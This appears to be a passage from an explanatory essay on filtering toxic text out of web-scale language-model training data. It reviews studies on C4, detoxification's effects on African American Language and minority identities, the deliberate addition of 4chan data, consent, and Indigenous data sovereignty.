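Baack replies that developers often filter the data badly when Common Crawl leaves filtering to them. Many reuse a few ready-made versions such as C4, whose makers had their own models to train and didn't update the filters after criticism. Developers also use Common Crawl partly out of habit. The team that built ROOTS, an open multilingual corpus, included filtered Common Crawl text because leaving it out might have made their model hard to compare with earlier ones. Baack proposes that independent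 organisations filter the archive continuously and publish their methods, and that Common Crawl publish toxicity evaluations of its data.

These positions are easier to reconcile if curators label pages instead of deleting them. Common Crawl could keep a hateful page and attach a toxicity score, which developers could ignore, correct or filter by. The scores would be wrong about as often as today's filters, but developers could fix a wrong score much more easily than they could recover a deleted page.

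### Models trained without toxic text

Several teams have trained models on filtered and unfiltered data to find out what removing toxic text does. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 and on three versions of it without the pages that scored highest on Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. They gave each model harmless prompts and generated 25 continuations of each prompt. The second column below gives the percentage of prompts for which Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic. The other columns give the models' prediction loss on pages from C4.

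| C4 pages kept | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Loss on least toxic pages | Loss on most toxic pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Filtering made the models less toxic, and the mildest filter achieved more than half of the total reduction while barely affecting loss on clean pages.

Filtering raised loss unevenly, however. Loss rose more on tweets in AAL than on tweets in White-aligned English, even though the model trained on unfiltered data already had a higher loss on AAL (5.53 against 4.77). It also rose more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than on those about actors, which the unfiltered model had predicted equally well. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Some of the overall rise could come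 from training on less text. A comparison with a model trained on a random 22% of C4 would measure this effect.

Human raters judged fewer continuations toxic after filtering, a benefit that these losses don't measure. With the strictest filter, the share judged toxic fell from about 11% to 2% when the prompts were tweets in AAL, and from 10% to 4% when they were in White-aligned English. These figures come from only 100 samples each, but AAL users seem to have gained at least as much from this reduction as users of White-aligned English. Perspective still gave higher toxicity scores to the continuations of AAL tweets, and after strong filtering, the raters judged most of what it scored as highly toxic to be harmless. Of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

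Loss can also understate the harm. Welbl and colleagues proved this for a filter that blocks a model's output after training. If the filter lets through at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of any kind of text, the loss per token on a document of $n$ tokens rises by at most

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}.$$

If a filter blocks 99 of every 100 texts about a group, the system could write about that group a hundred times less often than before, even though the per-token loss on a 200-token text would rise by no more than 0.023.

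Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern when they detoxified GPT-2 after its pretraining. One method, which steers the model away from text that a classifier rates as toxic, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method, GeDi, the ratio of perplexity on AAL to perplexity on White-aligned English rose from about 3 to almost 400 as the researchers increased the strength of detoxification. GeDi's default strength made perplexity nearly infinite, so they used a much weaker setting when they compared it with the other methods. Human raters comparing the outputs also found that the detoxified models changed the subject more often when the prompt was in AAL.

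Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all their methods used. Annotators who didn't know AAL had marked harmless examples as toxic, and many truly toxic comments mention minorities in order to attack them. A detoxification method trained on these labels learns to avoid the dialect and the identity terms as well as the abuse. If that explanation is right, better labels would reduce the harm without giving up the filter.

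Removing toxic text also makes a model worse at recognising it. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models to identify hateful or offensive posts. Models pretrained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were worst at this task, and the best had been pretrained on data with the *least* toxic pages removed. Toxicity filtering also lowered question-answering performance, by 2.7% when 61% of C4 remained. Having less text can't fully explain the drop, because the quality filter left only 46% of C4 and still raised performance.

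Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering made models more likely to produce toxic text. The books in the Pile scored high for quality but contained far more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. A developer who filters only for quality may therefore make a model more abusive.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added toxic text to clean data. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racism and abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training text. The researchers then tried several ways of making the trained models less toxic. One was steering, in which they found the direction in the model's internal activations that corresponded to toxicity and pushed the activations the other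 way as the model generated text.

The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is an average score from 0 to 100 on prompts from Toxigen, a test about 13 demographic groups. Loss measures how well the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
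| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was at first more toxic than the model trained on clean data, but it was less toxic after every detoxification treatment. The extra reduction in toxicity was tiny with supervised fine-tuning and large with preference training, which is closer to how companies train chatbots. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean-data model was with strong steering, and it lost much less of its general ability.

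Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts to represent than dimensions to put them in, so their directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

In a tiny artificial model, the rarer a pattern was in the training data, the more entangled its representation was with others. If toxicity is rare in the data, the direction that represents it in a model may overlap with the direction for something harmless, and steering the model away from toxicity would then suppress both.

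The same reasoning would apply to minority groups. A model that has seen very little ordinary AAL, or few everyday mentions of gay people, might represent them similarly to toxic text. Detoxifying the model would then suppress them too, as Xu's team observed. In that case, adding ordinary text from these groups to the training data could help as much as adding abusive text. This remains speculation until someone measures how well steered models predict such ordinary text.

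Li and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether developers should filter toxic data, although they call their result a definitive answer. The models were small, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity. Anyone who can download such a model can also leave out the steering, and would then have a more abusive model than one trained on clean data. The researchers also report that steering protected the 4chan model better against prompts designed to break its safeguards, which succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the clean model. That is a difference of 15 out of 200 prompts, which could be chance. Their more modest conclusion, that developers should test a filter on the finished model and not only on the pretrained one, is well supported.

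### People who don't want to be included

Jo and Gebru point out that whether a group benefits from being in the data depends on the use, whereas both sides so far have assumed that it does. A system that detects skin cancer needs pictures of every skin colour, or it will miss tumours in some patients. A face recognition system that works better on a persecuted minority makes its members easier to track down. Jo and Gebru also cite research showing that US government face recognition benchmarks used images of vulnerable people without their consent. People whose pages end up in a general web corpus can't weigh the benefits and risks, because nobody knows in advance what models trained on the corpus will do.

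Repeating a small language's text to raise its share of the training data can also reduce privacy. Models tend to memorise repeated pages, which may include names, addresses and family stories, and researchers have extracted individual training examples from language models by querying them. In a community of a few thousand people, a name and a village may be enough to identify someone.

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that an Indigenous people should control the collection and use of data about its members, lands and culture. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, call for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. These principles conflict with the view that a machine may read whatever a person may read. A community might publish a traditional story for visitors to its website and still object to a company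 training a commercial model on it.

The technical means of refusing don't fit this principle well, because whoever runs a website controls its robots.txt file. A museum that has posted recordings of a people's songs can admit or block Common Crawl without asking them. Jo and Gebru suggest letting contributors mark how sensitive their material is and who may use it, and point to Mukurtu, a community archive project, as a way for cultures to choose how they are represented. Models will probably continue to perform poorly in a language whose speakers withhold their text, but under this principle the speakers decide whether to accept that.

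People may not want a model to talk as they do. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked university students who had grown up with AAL and used it often to rate chatbot conversations. In the text version, 12 students compared replies in mainstream English with replies that three language models had rewritten in light, medium or heavy AAL. Mainstream English scored best on every measure, and its lead was largest for trustworthiness and suitability to the chatbot's role.

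The result was different for speech. Eight students rated spoken versions and gave the highest ratings to an African American voice reading mainstream English. Light use of AAL in that voice also improved ratings for warmth and similarity to the listener, but heavy use lowered most ratings.

These students may have disliked poor imitations more than AAL itself. The heavy versions relied on altered spellings, and students commented that most of the models sounded like young men, although the instructions asked for a middle-aged woman. The groups were also very small. Preferences may vary a lot among AAL speakers, since Deas and colleagues' annotators barely agreed on which AAL texts a model should be allowed to produce. The researchers take this as a reason to involve more AAL speakers in development. Another approach is to ask people whether they would like a setting to choose the dialect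 themselves or a system that matches how they speak, as in the questionnaire in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025).

Finch's results are a weak argument for leaving AAL out of training data. A person who wants answers in mainstream English may still write questions in AAL, and the model has to understand them. The imitations may also have been so poor partly because the data contained too little AAL.

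### Who selects, and who can check

Any web archive has to select pages. Common Crawl does this through its ranking and quota, and the quota reflects a judgement about quality made when it collects pages. Common Crawl can fairly say that it doesn't remove pages for their opinions, but its ranking still affects which communities' pages it collects.

The practical dispute is therefore over which data to select, who selects it and whether outsiders can examine those choices. Jo and Gebru recommend recording everything added to or removed from a dataset and having more than one person supervise the process. Baack suggests that Common Crawl explain its collection decisions publicly, create a formal way to request changes to the crawl, and use its licence to require developers to disclose how they filter the data.

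Records matter because almost every filter in use has had effects its makers didn't intend. Outsiders found the faults in C4's blocklist because Google had published the rules. Longpre and colleagues complain that even developers who list their filters rarely say why they chose them or what effect the filters had. According to Baack, leading companies increasingly disclose nothing about their pretraining data, so a minority group can't find out that its pages were removed, let alone object.
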